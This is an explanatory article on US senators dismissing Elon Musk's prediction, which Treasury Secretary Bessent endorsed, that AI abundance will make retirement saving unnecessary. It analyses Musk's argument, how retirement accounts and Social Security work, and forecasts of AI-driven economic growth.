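# Senators' rejection of Elon Musk's claim that AI will make retirement accounts unnecessary

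## What the senators said, and what they were answering

In the last week of July 2026, US senators dismissed a prediction by Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, that artificial intelligence will soon make saving for retirement pointless. Musk had said this before, but this time Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had just agreed with him on national television.

Americans save for old age mostly through tax-advantaged retirement accounts, the best known of which is the 401(k), offered through an employer. They also have Social Security, the public pension, as a base. Musk predicts that if AI and robots can produce nearly anything for anyone, a condition he calls abundance, a 67-year-old will not need the savings in a retirement account.

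### Bessent's answer to Hannity

On the evening of Monday 27 July, the Fox News host Sean Hannity asked Bessent whether he believed Musk's claim. Bessent replied, "I do, but I think I would change the timeline," as Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026) reported the next morning. He praised Musk as an inventor and investor, called him "normally early", and said the country was building an economy beyond anything people can imagine. He added that a quarter of the jobs in 2026 did not exist in 2000.

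Taken literally, Bessent's endorsement still leaves many people with a reason to save, because he thinks Musk tends to be early. Musk had told the podcast host Peter Diamandis earlier in the year that nobody need worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years off. Bessent gave no date of his own, but he presumably meant later. A worker who is 50 in 2026 turns 67 in 2043, and on Musk's dates abundance might just about have arrived by then. If it comes ten years late, that worker will need enough money to live on for ten years first.

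Bessent had sounded quite different eight months earlier. In November 2025, Musk told a panel at a US-Saudi economic summit that work might become optional, something people do for pleasure, just as some grow vegetables they could buy in a shop. Bessent disagreed on another Fox News programme, *The Ingraham Angle*. *Bessent Disagrees With Musk's 'Optional Work' Future* (Bose, 2025) quoted him as saying "I think there's always going to be work". He argued that more jobs have always followed gains in productivity. Bessent said that elevator operators have gone, but nobody back then foresaw jobs in an Apple Store.

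The two views are barely compatible. People could go on working without needing to save if something other than savings supported them in old age, such as a far more generous public pension, or prices so low that the present pension covers everything. Bessent mentioned nothing like this to Hannity. His figure about new jobs repeats the November argument, and it fits poorly with the claim he was agreeing to, because people in jobs that don't exist yet will still grow old and need something to live on when their wages stop.

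Bessent's confidence in growth has stayed constant. In the summer of 2025, Musk was warning that the administration's tax bill would add $5 trillion to the deficit. Bessent said he admired Musk's "leadership on rockets" but added, "I will take care of the finances", the line behind the Washington Examiner's headline *Scott Bessent mocks Musk’s advice*. He argued that the bill would set off unprecedented growth. In June 2026, the week he testified to the Senate Finance Committee on his department's budget, he vowed that "the senior citizen does not get less benefits". Lichtenberg (2026), in *10,000 Boomers a day, $39 trillion in debt, and no benefit cuts*, described him as staking Social Security on the Trump economy. His "I do" on 27 July may therefore owe more to his usual optimism about growth than to any close study of Musk's reasoning.

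### The answers at the Capitol

The journalist Aaron Rupar drew attention to the Hannity exchange online. Within days, Matt Laslo, who covers Congress for the left-leaning news site Raw Story, was asking senators about it. His article, *'Delusional'* (2026), appeared on Friday 31 July.

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said, "I would recommend that Americans still plan for retirement," and told them to use their retirement accounts to do it. He had not seen the details of what Musk or Bessent had claimed. He also doesn't need a 401(k) himself. His official disclosure puts his wealth at up to $293 million, he co-owns the Chicago Cubs, and he and his siblings inherited a trust that Bloomberg estimates is worth as much as $9 billion. This doesn't make his advice bad, but it was a rule of thumb that a financial adviser would have given in 1995, and it involved no judgement about what AI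 will or won't do.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and frequent critic of the technology industry, came closer to making an argument. In an elevator, Laslo asked him whether AI would make workers' future so good that they would no longer need retirement accounts "in our lifetime". Hawley laughed. "I'd just be satisfied if it didn't take all the jobs," he said. He added that new jobs and higher wages would be great, but when Laslo asked if he had seen evidence of them, he said no. He wants to see data first, and he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, have sponsored a bill that would require companies to report the jobs they cut and create because of AI.

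Hawley's point is more about the transition to abundance than about abundance itself. Most people live on wages, and if AI takes those away before anything replaces them, workers who stopped saving will be worse off than those who continued. Musk also expects people to live well without working. Hawley did not raise this in the elevator, but he rejects it as a goal in his 2026 opinion piece, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*: "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem." He thinks it makes the problem worse, so he would presumably object to Musk's future even if it arrived on time and reached everybody.

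John Boozman of Arkansas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Agriculture Committee, said, "I don't have a clue what they were talking about." He may have been expressing scorn, or he may just not have followed the story, so it is hard to count the remark as a rebuttal.

Laslo also got an answer from Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, who was at the Capitol that week to meet with senators. "I don't think that's right," he said of the prediction. Altman knows far more about the technology than anyone else Laslo quoted and has strong commercial reasons to talk up what it will do, so his denial carries some weight. But he and Musk are business rivals with a long public quarrel, and his remark does not settle much because he gave no reason for it. It could mean that he doubts the abundance will come, that it will be shared, or that anyone should rely on it for retirement.

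Boozman, Ricketts and Hawley are Republicans, like the president Bessent serves, so partisanship is a poor explanation for their answers. Raw Story described the dismissals as bipartisan. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, had answered an earlier version of Musk's claim in December 2025. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he was incredulous about how such a future would come about at a time of record inequality.

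In a floor speech from early 2026, published in the official record on GovInfo, a senator went through forecasts by Musk, Bill Gates and the heads of AI companies. The senator said of Musk, who predicted that AI and robots will replace all jobs, "Maybe we should take him seriously." A person can fully accept that forecast and still find the retirement claim absurd, since the question of what people will live on becomes more pressing the more jobs one expects to disappear.

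### How much the interviews can bear

The most widely repeated word was "delusional". Raw Story put it in quotation marks in its headline, and a day later International Business Times UK's *'That's Delusional'* (2026) did the same. Neither headline names a speaker, so it is safest to attribute the word to the headlines rather than to a senator. It does not describe the tone of Ricketts, who was polite, or of Boozman, who was baffled.

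The International Business Times article also had a subheading saying that senators of both parties were urging Americans to keep saving, which made a few remarks in a corridor sound like something close to a Senate position. Of Boozman, Ricketts and Hawley, only Ricketts urged people to save. Hawley talked about jobs, and Boozman offered no advice.

But these were corridor remarks gathered by one outlet. Reporters in the Capitol stop senators on the way to votes and get a sentence or two, often about a story the senator has not read. The Senate held no vote or hearing on Musk's prediction, and no group of senators issued a joint statement. Laslo's questions also shaped the answers he got. He asked Hawley about "our lifetime", a looser timeframe than Musk's 10 or 20 years that should have been easier to agree with, but Hawley still would not agree.

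Raw Story reported that it could not find a single senator who shared Musk's view, even though the Treasury secretary had just made that view respectable for Republicans. How much this shows depends on how many senators Laslo asked. Politicians also have their own reasons for caution, since voters over 60 turn out in large numbers and telling people to save carries little political risk. The interviews are decent evidence that Musk's claim had no open supporters in the Senate that week, but very weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

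### What Ricketts was telling people to keep

A 401(k) takes its name from a section of the US tax code that Congress enacted in 1978. The worker chooses a share of pay to save, the employer sends it from each paycheck to the account, and the worker picks investments from a menu of funds. An individual retirement account (IRA), which Congress created in 1974, is one that a person opens on their own at a bank or broker.

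Before these accounts spread, a worker with a retirement plan most likely had a traditional pension, which paid a monthly sum for life. According to IDC, a fund industry body, the employer bore the risk that the investments would do badly. With a 401(k), the worker bears that risk. Pension plans covered almost 40 per cent of working-age Americans in 1980, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2015), a bankers' trade magazine. Such pensions survive mostly in state and local government.

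Many employers add money to their workers' retirement contributions, called the match. Suppose a worker earning $80,000 contributes 5 per cent, or $4,000, and the employer adds 50 cents for each dollar, so the account receives $6,000. The worker owes no income tax on the $4,000 that year, so at a tax rate of 22 per cent, take-home pay falls by $3,120. In return, the worker owns $6,000 of investments, which will be taxed later. A worker who stops contributing because of Musk's forecast loses the match immediately, whether or not the forecast proves right.

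The other advantage, tax deferral, builds slowly. An example is $1,000 of pay invested for 30 years at a return of 5 per cent a year, with a tax rate of 22 per cent both now and in retirement.

- Inside the account the whole $1,000 grows, to about $4,322. The saver then pays 22 per cent on withdrawal and keeps about $3,371.
- Outside it, the saver pays the 22 per cent first and invests $780. If a 15 per cent tax then takes a slice of every year's return, the money grows at 4.25 per cent instead of 5, to about $2,719.

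With the same pay and the same investment, the saver ends up with roughly a quarter more by using the account. In a Roth account, the other common type, money is taxed on the way in and not on the way out, which gives the same $3,371 if the tax rates are equal. In exchange, the saver gives up easy access to the money, since withdrawals before the age of 59½ usually incur a 10 per cent penalty on top of the tax.

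IDC's *Does America Face a "Retirement Crisis"?* reports that retirement assets of all kinds grew from less than $29,000 per household in 1975 to more than $220,000 in 2017, after inflation. The industry has an interest in showing this growth, and the figure is an average, raised by a minority of very large balances. The Richmond Fed (2024), one of the regional banks of the US central bank, cites a survey in which just over 54 per cent of families had a retirement account of any kind in 2022, so Ricketts was recommending something that nearly half of families did not have.

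Nearly all of them can expect Social Security, which has no individual accounts. Workers and employers each pay a tax of 6.2 per cent on wages up to a ceiling, and the government passes most of it on to people who have already retired. A retiree's benefit depends on past earnings, rises with prices and lasts for life. When the tax brought in more than the benefits cost, the surplus went into a trust fund, which may hold only US Treasury securities. That fund is shrinking, and in June 2026 its trustees projected that the main part of it would run out in 2032.

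### Why the Treasury secretary's view counts

Senators do not usually have to answer for rich men's opinions about retirement, but Bessent's office made this one awkward. As Treasury secretary, he oversees the Internal Revenue Service, which applies the tax rules for 401(k)s and IRAs, and is by law the managing trustee of the Social Security trust funds. When a Treasury secretary says on television that he believes people won't need to save, some viewers will reasonably hear it as guidance.

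The guidance was also odd because Bessent's department was working on Trump Accounts that same month. The 2025 tax law created these investment accounts for American children, with $1,000 from the Treasury for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Families can add up to $5,000 a year from taxed income, and Fortune (2025) likened the rules to those of an IRA. Bessent has said that the first thing he would advise all parents to do is sign up their children. In an interview transcribed in Grabien's *Sec. Bessent*, he calls the scheme "the greatest real-time experiment of all time".

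Bessent has also tied the accounts directly to retirement. At the end of July 2025 he called them "a back door for privatizing Social Security", and said it would be "a game changer" if they grew to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a person's old age. Axios' *Treasury Secretary Bessent under fire over Social Security comments* (2025) reported the backlash, in which the head of the campaign group Social Security Works accused the administration of plotting to privatise the programme. The plan assumes that people in the second half of the century will want large private savings.

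The Treasury launched the accounts in early July 2026, three weeks before the Hannity interview. *White House floats Trump Accounts for 'grown-ups'* (Datoc, 2026) reported at the time that President Trump was working with Congress on a version for adults. By 6 August more than 7 million children had signed up, according to a Republican speech in the Congressional Record (2026). A child born in 2026 turns 18 in 2044, shortly before the 20-year mark after which Musk thinks savings will not matter. Bessent can believe in both the accounts and the forecast only if his changed timeline is much longer than Musk's.

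Musk has seen the conflict. He made his December 2025 claim on X, his social media platform, in reply to the investor Ray Dalio, who had announced that he and his wife would put money into these same children's accounts. The senators' answers did not change his mind either. By November 2026 he had repeated the prediction, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) had reported warnings from seven financial and technology experts against acting on it.

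## What Musk predicts, and the argument behind it

Musk developed his claim about retirement accounts over about a year, in podcasts, interviews and posts on X. He was often answering a question about something else, and the dates and wording changed over time.

### What he said, and when

On 19 November 2025, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, Musk predicted that work would become optional, "like playing sports or a video game" or growing one's own vegetables. In the transcript published by Shimabukuro (2025), Musk says he expects this in the long term, then adds, "Maybe it's 10-20 years." At the same event, he, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang and Saudi officials announced a 500-megawatt AI data centre, according to TVB News' *Musk and Huang on AI and robotics* (2025).

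Eleven days later, on the podcast *People by WTF*, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Musk told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that working would be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as few as 10. When Kamath asked what money would be in the future, Musk said, "I think long term, I think money disappears as a concept," and pointed to Iain Banks's Culture novels, which describe a far-future society without money. He gave a date for work becoming optional but none for the end of money. *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) soon gave the same date for both.

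Musk gave the advice about saving in December, in his reply to Ray Dalio about Trump Accounts. Dalio had mentioned that the computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife were giving $6.25 billion to the scheme. Musk called this a nice gesture but, as Common Dreams quoted him, foresaw "no poverty in the future, and so no need to save money". His reason was that there would be "universal high income", his term for a generous living standard that everyone would have without working.

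The best-known version of the prediction comes from a January 2026 episode of Peter Diamandis's *Moonshots* podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). Diamandis had just raised what he called an important question, whether the government would tax the huge profits of automated companies and hand the money out, since somebody has to be able to buy what the robots make. Musk answered with what he called a side recommendation, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement," and added, "In like 10 or 20 years it won't matter." He addressed how people would afford to buy things only later in the conversation, when he said he hoped the government could "just issue people free money".

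Musk sidestepped another question in much the same way in July, when Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked how his companies would make money in ten years. "Money won't matter in 2036," he replied in *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), which The Economist published four days before Hannity put the retirement claim to Bessent. He reasoned that people want money only to buy goods and services, so they will have no use for it once robots supply more than anyone could consume. He then conceded, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure."

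That was Musk's boldest claim about money. In June, around the stock market listing that made him a trillionaire, he had said only that money "will stop being relevant" in the future, according to *Despite his new trillionaire status* (Rogelberg, 2026). By September the claim had softened again, at least in the headline *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026).

Then, early on Thursday 29 October, Musk returned to the subject of saving. *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the post that prompted him, in which an X user wrote that the coming abundance justified her questionable financial decisions, but told people not to be "totally reckless". Musk replied, without repeating her caution, that putting money aside "for the distant future is pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance", as *Elon Musk,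 Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money Is "Pointless"* (Landymore, 2026) reported the same day.

### Five claims that people run together

In these remarks, Musk predicts that work will become optional, that goods will become abundant, that everyone will get a universal high income, and that money will lose its function. He also advises people to stop saving now. He moves between these five points as if each implied the next, but none does.

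**Work could become optional without abundance.** If robots learned every job by 2040 but cost as much to run as the workers they replaced, employers would no longer need people, but the country would make no more cars, houses or hip replacements than before. If the government shared out the output, people could stop working and live about as well as the average person does in 2026, but they could not have everything they can think of.

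"Optional" is also ambiguous here. The gardener in Musk's comparison can grow vegetables as a hobby because he can afford to buy them at the store. A bookkeeper who has lost her job and has no other income is also free not to work, but she still needs the money.

**Goods could become abundant without a high income for everyone.** Recorded music is already about as plentiful as Musk thinks everything will be, but its abundance doesn't help people pay their rent. If robots cut all prices by 90 per cent, a family that still earned $60,000 could buy what used to take $600,000, but a family whose income had fallen to zero still couldn't buy anything.

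**Money could work as usual even if everyone had a high income.** If the Treasury paid every adult $150,000 a year, people would still use money to buy things, and some would save part of it for a bigger house. The Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?*, a free-market critique of the July interview, asks why Musk wants to send out payments if money is not going to matter. It suggests that he means them only for the transition. That would resolve the contradiction, but it also means that money and savings matter throughout the transition.

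Saving now could still be sensible even if money later loses its function. A 62-year-old who plans to retire in 2029 would have seven years of bills to pay before the start of 2036, even if money became useless then. Musk's concession to Beddoes fully covers this case.

Saving could also still matter in a society without money, because a retirement account mostly holds shares and bonds, which are claims on companies and governments. In a 2022 interview that Storyboard18 reported, Musk described money as a database that lets people exchange services and shift those exchanges over time. Shifting exchanges over time is a fair definition of saving, but people can also do it by owning things. A society could abolish the dollar and still give the owners of robots first claim on what the robots make, and a share in a robot company would then be valuable.

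### "In 10 or 20 years"

Sources punctuate the January remark in two ways. The Singju Post's transcript ends the sentence after "retirement", so 10 or 20 years is when savings will stop mattering. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, ends it after "years", so Musk is telling people not to save "for retirement in 10 or 20 years". Dellinger punctuates it the same way.

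With the later full stop, the remark is advice for people who will retire between 2036 and 2046, who are now about 47 to 57 if they retire at 67. The earlier full stop makes it a forecast about everybody, so a 64-year-old about to retire would need savings only for the first part of retirement.

The spoken words alone don't show where the full stop belongs. The transcript's version is probably right, because everywhere else Musk's dates refer to the state of the world, never to the listener's age.

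The difference between 10 and 20 years matters a great deal to anyone planning for retirement. A 57-year-old might plan to retire in 2036 and draw $40,000 a year from savings. That person would need no retirement savings if money stops mattering in 10 years, but about $400,000, ignoring investment returns, if it takes 20. Musk gave the whole range in January and only its near end in July, without explaining what had since ruled out 2046.

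### The doubts he admits

Musk is less sure of this than the headlines suggest. He told Diamandis that he was more optimistic than most people but less optimistic than Diamandis. When Diamandis asked how the world could get universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk said, "Why not both?" and confirmed that he was predicting both. He expects the speed of change to terrify people. He also wondered whether people who get everything they want will like the result, since their jobs will no longer matter.

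In the same conversation, Musk said he had decided to look on the bright side, and that it is "better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right". He meant better for one's quality of life, which may be true, but it is a bad rule for retirement saving. An optimist who doesn't save and turns out to be wrong will be poor in old age, which is much worse than the few holidays a pessimist would miss by saving unnecessarily.

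In the July interview, Musk called abundance only the most likely outcome and made an exception for a global thermonuclear war, according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He said he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a day. When Beddoes reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, he replied that the risk was "not zero".

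Right after Musk gave his advice on *Moonshots*, Diamandis said, "Either we're not going to be here," and Musk added that otherwise nobody will need to save. Extinction would also make retirement saving pointless, but the two men left out every future in which AI makes the country a little or much richer and people still grow old and pay for things.

Musk told Diamandis that without AI and robots the United States would go bankrupt, because interest on the national debt is growing so fast. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that nothing else could solve the debt. This explains why he wants abundance, but it isn't evidence that abundance will come. If it doesn't come and he is right about bankruptcy, people who took his advice would have no savings in a country that couldn't afford to look after them.

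### The argument in steps

He has never set his reasoning out in order. Put together from these remarks, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI and robots will make goods and services abundant.
2. This will happen within 10 to 20 years.
3. Everyone will share in it, whatever they own.
4. Savings will then add nothing to anyone's life.
5. Therefore, saving now is wasted.

Musk argues at length that AI and robots will create abundance. He told Beddoes that an economy is the production of goods and the provision of services. He expects AI to take over the work people do on computers, and then to do physical work through humanoid robots. He says a robot's usefulness is the product of its AI software, its AI chips and its dexterity, all of which are improving exponentially. If each doubled every year, to use an illustrative rate, the robot would become eight times as useful every year. He also expects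 robots to eventually build more robots, though he grants that manufacturing is very difficult and that there is some limit on how fast their numbers can grow.

Musk also argues that competition will make the change fast. He says that inertia keeps firms employing people for work that AI could already do. But a firm that keeps humans in the process is like a spreadsheet in which somebody works out one cell by hand, and it will lose to a firm that doesn't. This is a reason to think that adoption will speed up once it starts, but it doesn't support a prediction for any particular decade.

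Musk has a financial stake in both premises, since SpaceX sells AI and Tesla is building the robots. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests".

Musk does far less to support the premise that everyone will share in the abundance. When Diamandis asked him how universal high income would work, Musk said he was open to ideas and did not have it all figured out. He has since offered two mechanisms, falling prices and government payments.

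In January, Musk's best guess was that prices would fall. He treats the price level as the ratio of the money supply to the output of goods and services. If output rises by 1,000 per cent, the figure he used with Beddoes, it becomes 11 times as large. If the money supply grows to 5 times its size over the same period, prices fall to 5/11 of their old level, a drop of about 55 per cent. The Mises Institute objects that he has left out how much money people want to hold, which also affects prices. By that reasoning, if people believed that money would be useless in 2036, they would hurry to spend it first, and prices would rise rather than fall.

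Even if Musk is right about deflation, it does not support his claim that saving for retirement will be unnecessary. Lower prices help people in proportion to the money they have, so they do least for those with no income and no savings. Savers would benefit greatly. If prices fell by 10 per cent a year for ten years, $10,000 kept in cash would buy what about $28,700 buys today. On the path Musk thought most likely, then, savings would be especially worth having in the years before money disappears.

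Government payments could reach people who own nothing. Musk told Beddoes that the Treasury should "simply issue people checks", and when she asked where the revenue would come from, he said that the government could create the money without causing inflation, as long as output grew faster than the money supply. He has not said how large the payments would be, who would qualify or what would make Congress vote for them. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* noted in June that even sympathetic readers had struggled to find a dollar figure or a funding plan. Musk also told Beddoes that he expected to pay many trillions of dollars in tax and was fine with it, but that tax would become somewhat irrelevant along with money.

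Il Foglio (2026), an Italian newspaper, commented on the July interview that there is "no teleportation" from present-day capitalism to automated abundance. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* that the investor Vinod Khosla, who is otherwise friendly to the forecast, accepted the 2036 date "only if the politics permits", a condition Musk mostly assumes will be met.

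Musk does have an argument for the claim that savings will add nothing. He told Beddoes that nobody needs money when machines supply more than any human could consume. That is plausible for food, clothing and perhaps medical care, but much less so for things that robots cannot make more of, like a house on a particular beach or a seat at the cup final. Kamath raised a version of this problem in November 2025, when he said that people are competitive and asked what they will compete for if everyone has enough. Musk replied that he was "not exactly sure", because nobody can see past the singularity, the point at which AI changes the world too fast to predict.

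He also told Kamath that some fundamental currency would survive the end of money, and that it would probably be energy. But then whoever owns the solar farms would be rich, and buying a stake in one would look a lot like saving for the future. Kamath objected that energy would also be free by then, so it could not store wealth. Musk answered that nobody can really store wealth anyway, only numbers in a database that get other people to do things. That may be true of a bank balance, but a solar farm keeps producing electricity whether or not anyone else works.

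Musk's advice about retirement saving follows only if all four premises are true, but he told Diamandis that any one would be enough: "If any of the things that we've said are true ..." Even if robots make everything, a retiree who gets no share of the output would still need savings, as would someone who retires in 2040 if widely shared abundance doesn't arrive until 2070. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all four at about 41 per cent.

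## Whether AI could make goods abundant within 20 years

Musk's first two premises are that AI and robots will make goods abundant, and that this will take 10 to 20 years. Both are claims about economic growth, where small differences in the yearly rate become enormous over two decades. The United States produces roughly $90,000 of goods and services per person each year. At different growth rates, and after inflation, that would become:

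| Growth per year | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 20 years | Output per person after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.5 | $134,000 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.7 | $239,000 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 6.7 | $605,000 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 190 | $17 million |

US output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for more than a century, and most people would not call the result abundance. Growth of 5 per cent a year for two decades would be faster than the United States has managed over any such period in peacetime. If the gains were widely shared, it could also pay for much larger public pensions. But people would still face trade-offs, such as choosing between a bigger house and an earlier retirement.

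Growth of 10 per cent a year is harder to judge. Over 20 years it would produce about as much growth as the country has had since 1929, when output per person was roughly a seventh of what it is now. Americans still need money when they are old, even though someone from 1929 might well call their lives abundant. Families that already earn $600,000 a year also save for retirement. Only the bottom row comes close to Musk's picture of machines supplying more than anyone could consume, and even at 30 per cent a year the economy would be just 14 times its present size by 2036, the date he gave The Economist.

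### The case for very fast growth

AI improved so quickly in 2026 that many older forecasts now look too low. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about double the score of its previous best model. A client would still have to reject most of the work, but at this pace, remote freelance work could be largely automatable well before 2036.

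There is also a theoretical reason to think that AI could break the old 2 per cent pattern. In standard growth models, a country can't get rich just by piling up machines, because it runs out of people to operate them. The tenth lathe in a workshop with three machinists adds very little. If AI and robots can replace the machinists as well, that limit goes away, and output can go into building more machines, which produce more output. In the simplest version of such a model, the economy's growth rate is

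*s / c − d*

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *c* is the cost of a machine measured in years of its own output, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose people reinvest 25 per cent, a machine takes three years to produce its own cost, and 5 per cent wear out. Growth is then about 3 per cent a year, which is nothing special. If instead a robot produces its own cost in one year, people reinvest 40 per cent and 10 per cent wear out, growth is 30 per cent.

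For explosive growth, then, machines must replace labour and also be cheap relative to what they make and quick to build. Musk's hope that robots will build robots concerns *c*.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They found growth of 30 per cent a year plausible once AI can do most human work, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent may be possible. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI, but even so, the low end of his range is well short of the growth required for the abundance Musk predicts, and the high end only approaches it.

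AI could also speed up growth by doing research. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. If AI gets as good at improving AI, or at designing batteries and factories, as it is at mathematics, progress in each could speed up progress in the others.

Progress has been slower in experimental research than in mathematical proof. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but developing a training method takes costly experiments and some judgment in choosing them. Most research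 that affects the price of food or housing is more like developing a training method.

### What most economists expect

Mainstream forecasts are much lower. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035 and nearly 3 per cent by 2055 in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025) gave a higher estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade in countries well placed to use AI, such as the United States. If AI added 1.3 points a year to 2 per cent growth for 20 years, output per person would reach 1.9 times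 its starting level.

Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably take on within ten years (4.6 per cent) by the average saving on each (14.4 per cent) to get 0.66 per cent. Both inputs came from studies of early chatbots, which mostly helped people write and code a bit faster. They look very low for agents that can complete two freelance projects in five on their own. If AI could take on 30 per cent of tasks and save half on each, the same method would give 15 per cent. His forecast is probably too low, but even the higher figure is far from abundance.

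Productivity statistics do not yet show a break from past trends either. US output per hour grew by 1.9 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2025, slightly below the average since the 1940s, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported an annual rate of 4.9 per cent for that quarter alone. These figures are little evidence of what productivity will be in 2036, because the most capable AI agents are only months old and firms can take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electric motors in factories.

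### Power, permits and weak links

Although AI can write a program in an hour, making goods also depends on physical processes it can't speed up, such as concrete setting. Musk himself stresses one physical limit, the supply of power. On 1 September 2026 he told a session of the G20 group of large economies that AI chips would be short of at least 15 gigawatts of power in 2027, according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026). He said chip production was rising by 40 to 50 per cent a year, while available power outside China was rising by only 10 to 20 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, chip production would grow 6.4-fold in five years and available power would double. Sam Altman had discussed energy as the binding constraint on building chips a year earlier, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

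Money alone won't expand the electricity supply quickly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical US power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection. To quadruple its electricity supply by 2036, a country would need to start work on much of the new capacity now.

Regulation also slows progress, sometimes for good reason. Musk asked the G20 governments to make new technology "default legal", and his own robotaxi shows the kind of scrutiny he objects to. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla's Cybercab started carrying passengers in Austin in September, and that the federal road safety agency has since sent the company 21 requests about how it certified that the car meets safety standards. Most people would want a regulator to check this, and robots that lift frail people out of the bath will presumably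 face similar questions.

Economists call such bottlenecks weak links. If work done on computers were a fifth of the economy and AI made it free and unlimited overnight, total output would still be limited, because people also need housing and other physical goods. When one kind of output is a fairly poor substitute for another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), making a share *s* of the economy unlimited multiplies total output by 1 / (1 − *s*). With *s* at a fifth, output rises by 25 per cent, not counting whatever the freed workers produce instead.

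### Musk's own estimate leaves most of it to robots

Twenty-five per cent is the middle of Musk's own estimate. In October 2026 he told Walter Isaacson that digital superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people but limited to work on computers, would raise world output by 20 to 30 per cent.

In his interview with Isaacson, Musk meant that with AI the world would produce 20 to 30 per cent more each year than it otherwise would, although The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* made this sound like a growth rate. The interview was the first episode of Isaacson's podcast *The Builders* and aired on 20 October. Some accounts, such as InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Без грошей і роботи* (2026), present the figure as a maximum, using the words "at most". In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a fuller Chinese translation, Musk gives no maximum. He calls the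 figure a rough estimate and puts it at about $30 trillion a year. He had given the G20 the same percentages in September, also without a maximum.

This gain is far larger than Acemoglu or Penn Wharton expect, but modest given Musk's belief that money will be useless in ten years. Spread over 20 years, it would add about 1 percentage point to the usual 2 per cent annual growth. Output per person would then reach 1.8 to 1.9 times today's level, which is less than halfway from the first row of the table to the second. On Musk's own numbers, then, progress in chatbots and coding agents will not make retirement accounts unnecessary.

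Musk compared digital AI to whales and dolphins, which have large brains but no hands and so can't change much of the world around them. In his view, robots have to do the physical work. At Davos in January, he had described output as the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. By September he had figures for both, telling the G20 there would be "well over a billion" humanoid robots in ten years, each producing five times as much as a human worker.

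Taken at face value, this means a billion such robots would do the work of 5 billion people. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so its labour force would in effect grow to 2.4 times its present size. Output would grow by as much if the supply of factories, materials and energy kept pace. Adding the digital gain and a decade of ordinary growth would bring the world economy to between three and four times its present size by 2036. In The Standard's report of the same talk, Musk says robots could make AI's gain ten times larger, which leads to the same estimate.

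That would be the fastest decade of growth in history. The increase would be about as large as the rise in American output per person since 1960, and Americans in 1960 would have been wrong to stop saving because their grandchildren would be rich. Musk goes further in the July interview, predicting what Cockatoo's transcript records as a "quasi-infinite economy", on the assumption that robots keep multiplying. He also described to Isaacson an economy a million times larger than the Earth's, which would involve launching material from the Moon.

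### Where the robots are

On 21 October 2026, the day after the Isaacson interview aired, Tesla announced that it had begun producing Optimus, its humanoid robot, in Fremont, California. Musk said on the earnings call that Tesla would not deliver Optimus to other companies until about the end of 2027, and that investors should not expect large sales that year (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Tesla gave no figures for output, orders or revenue.

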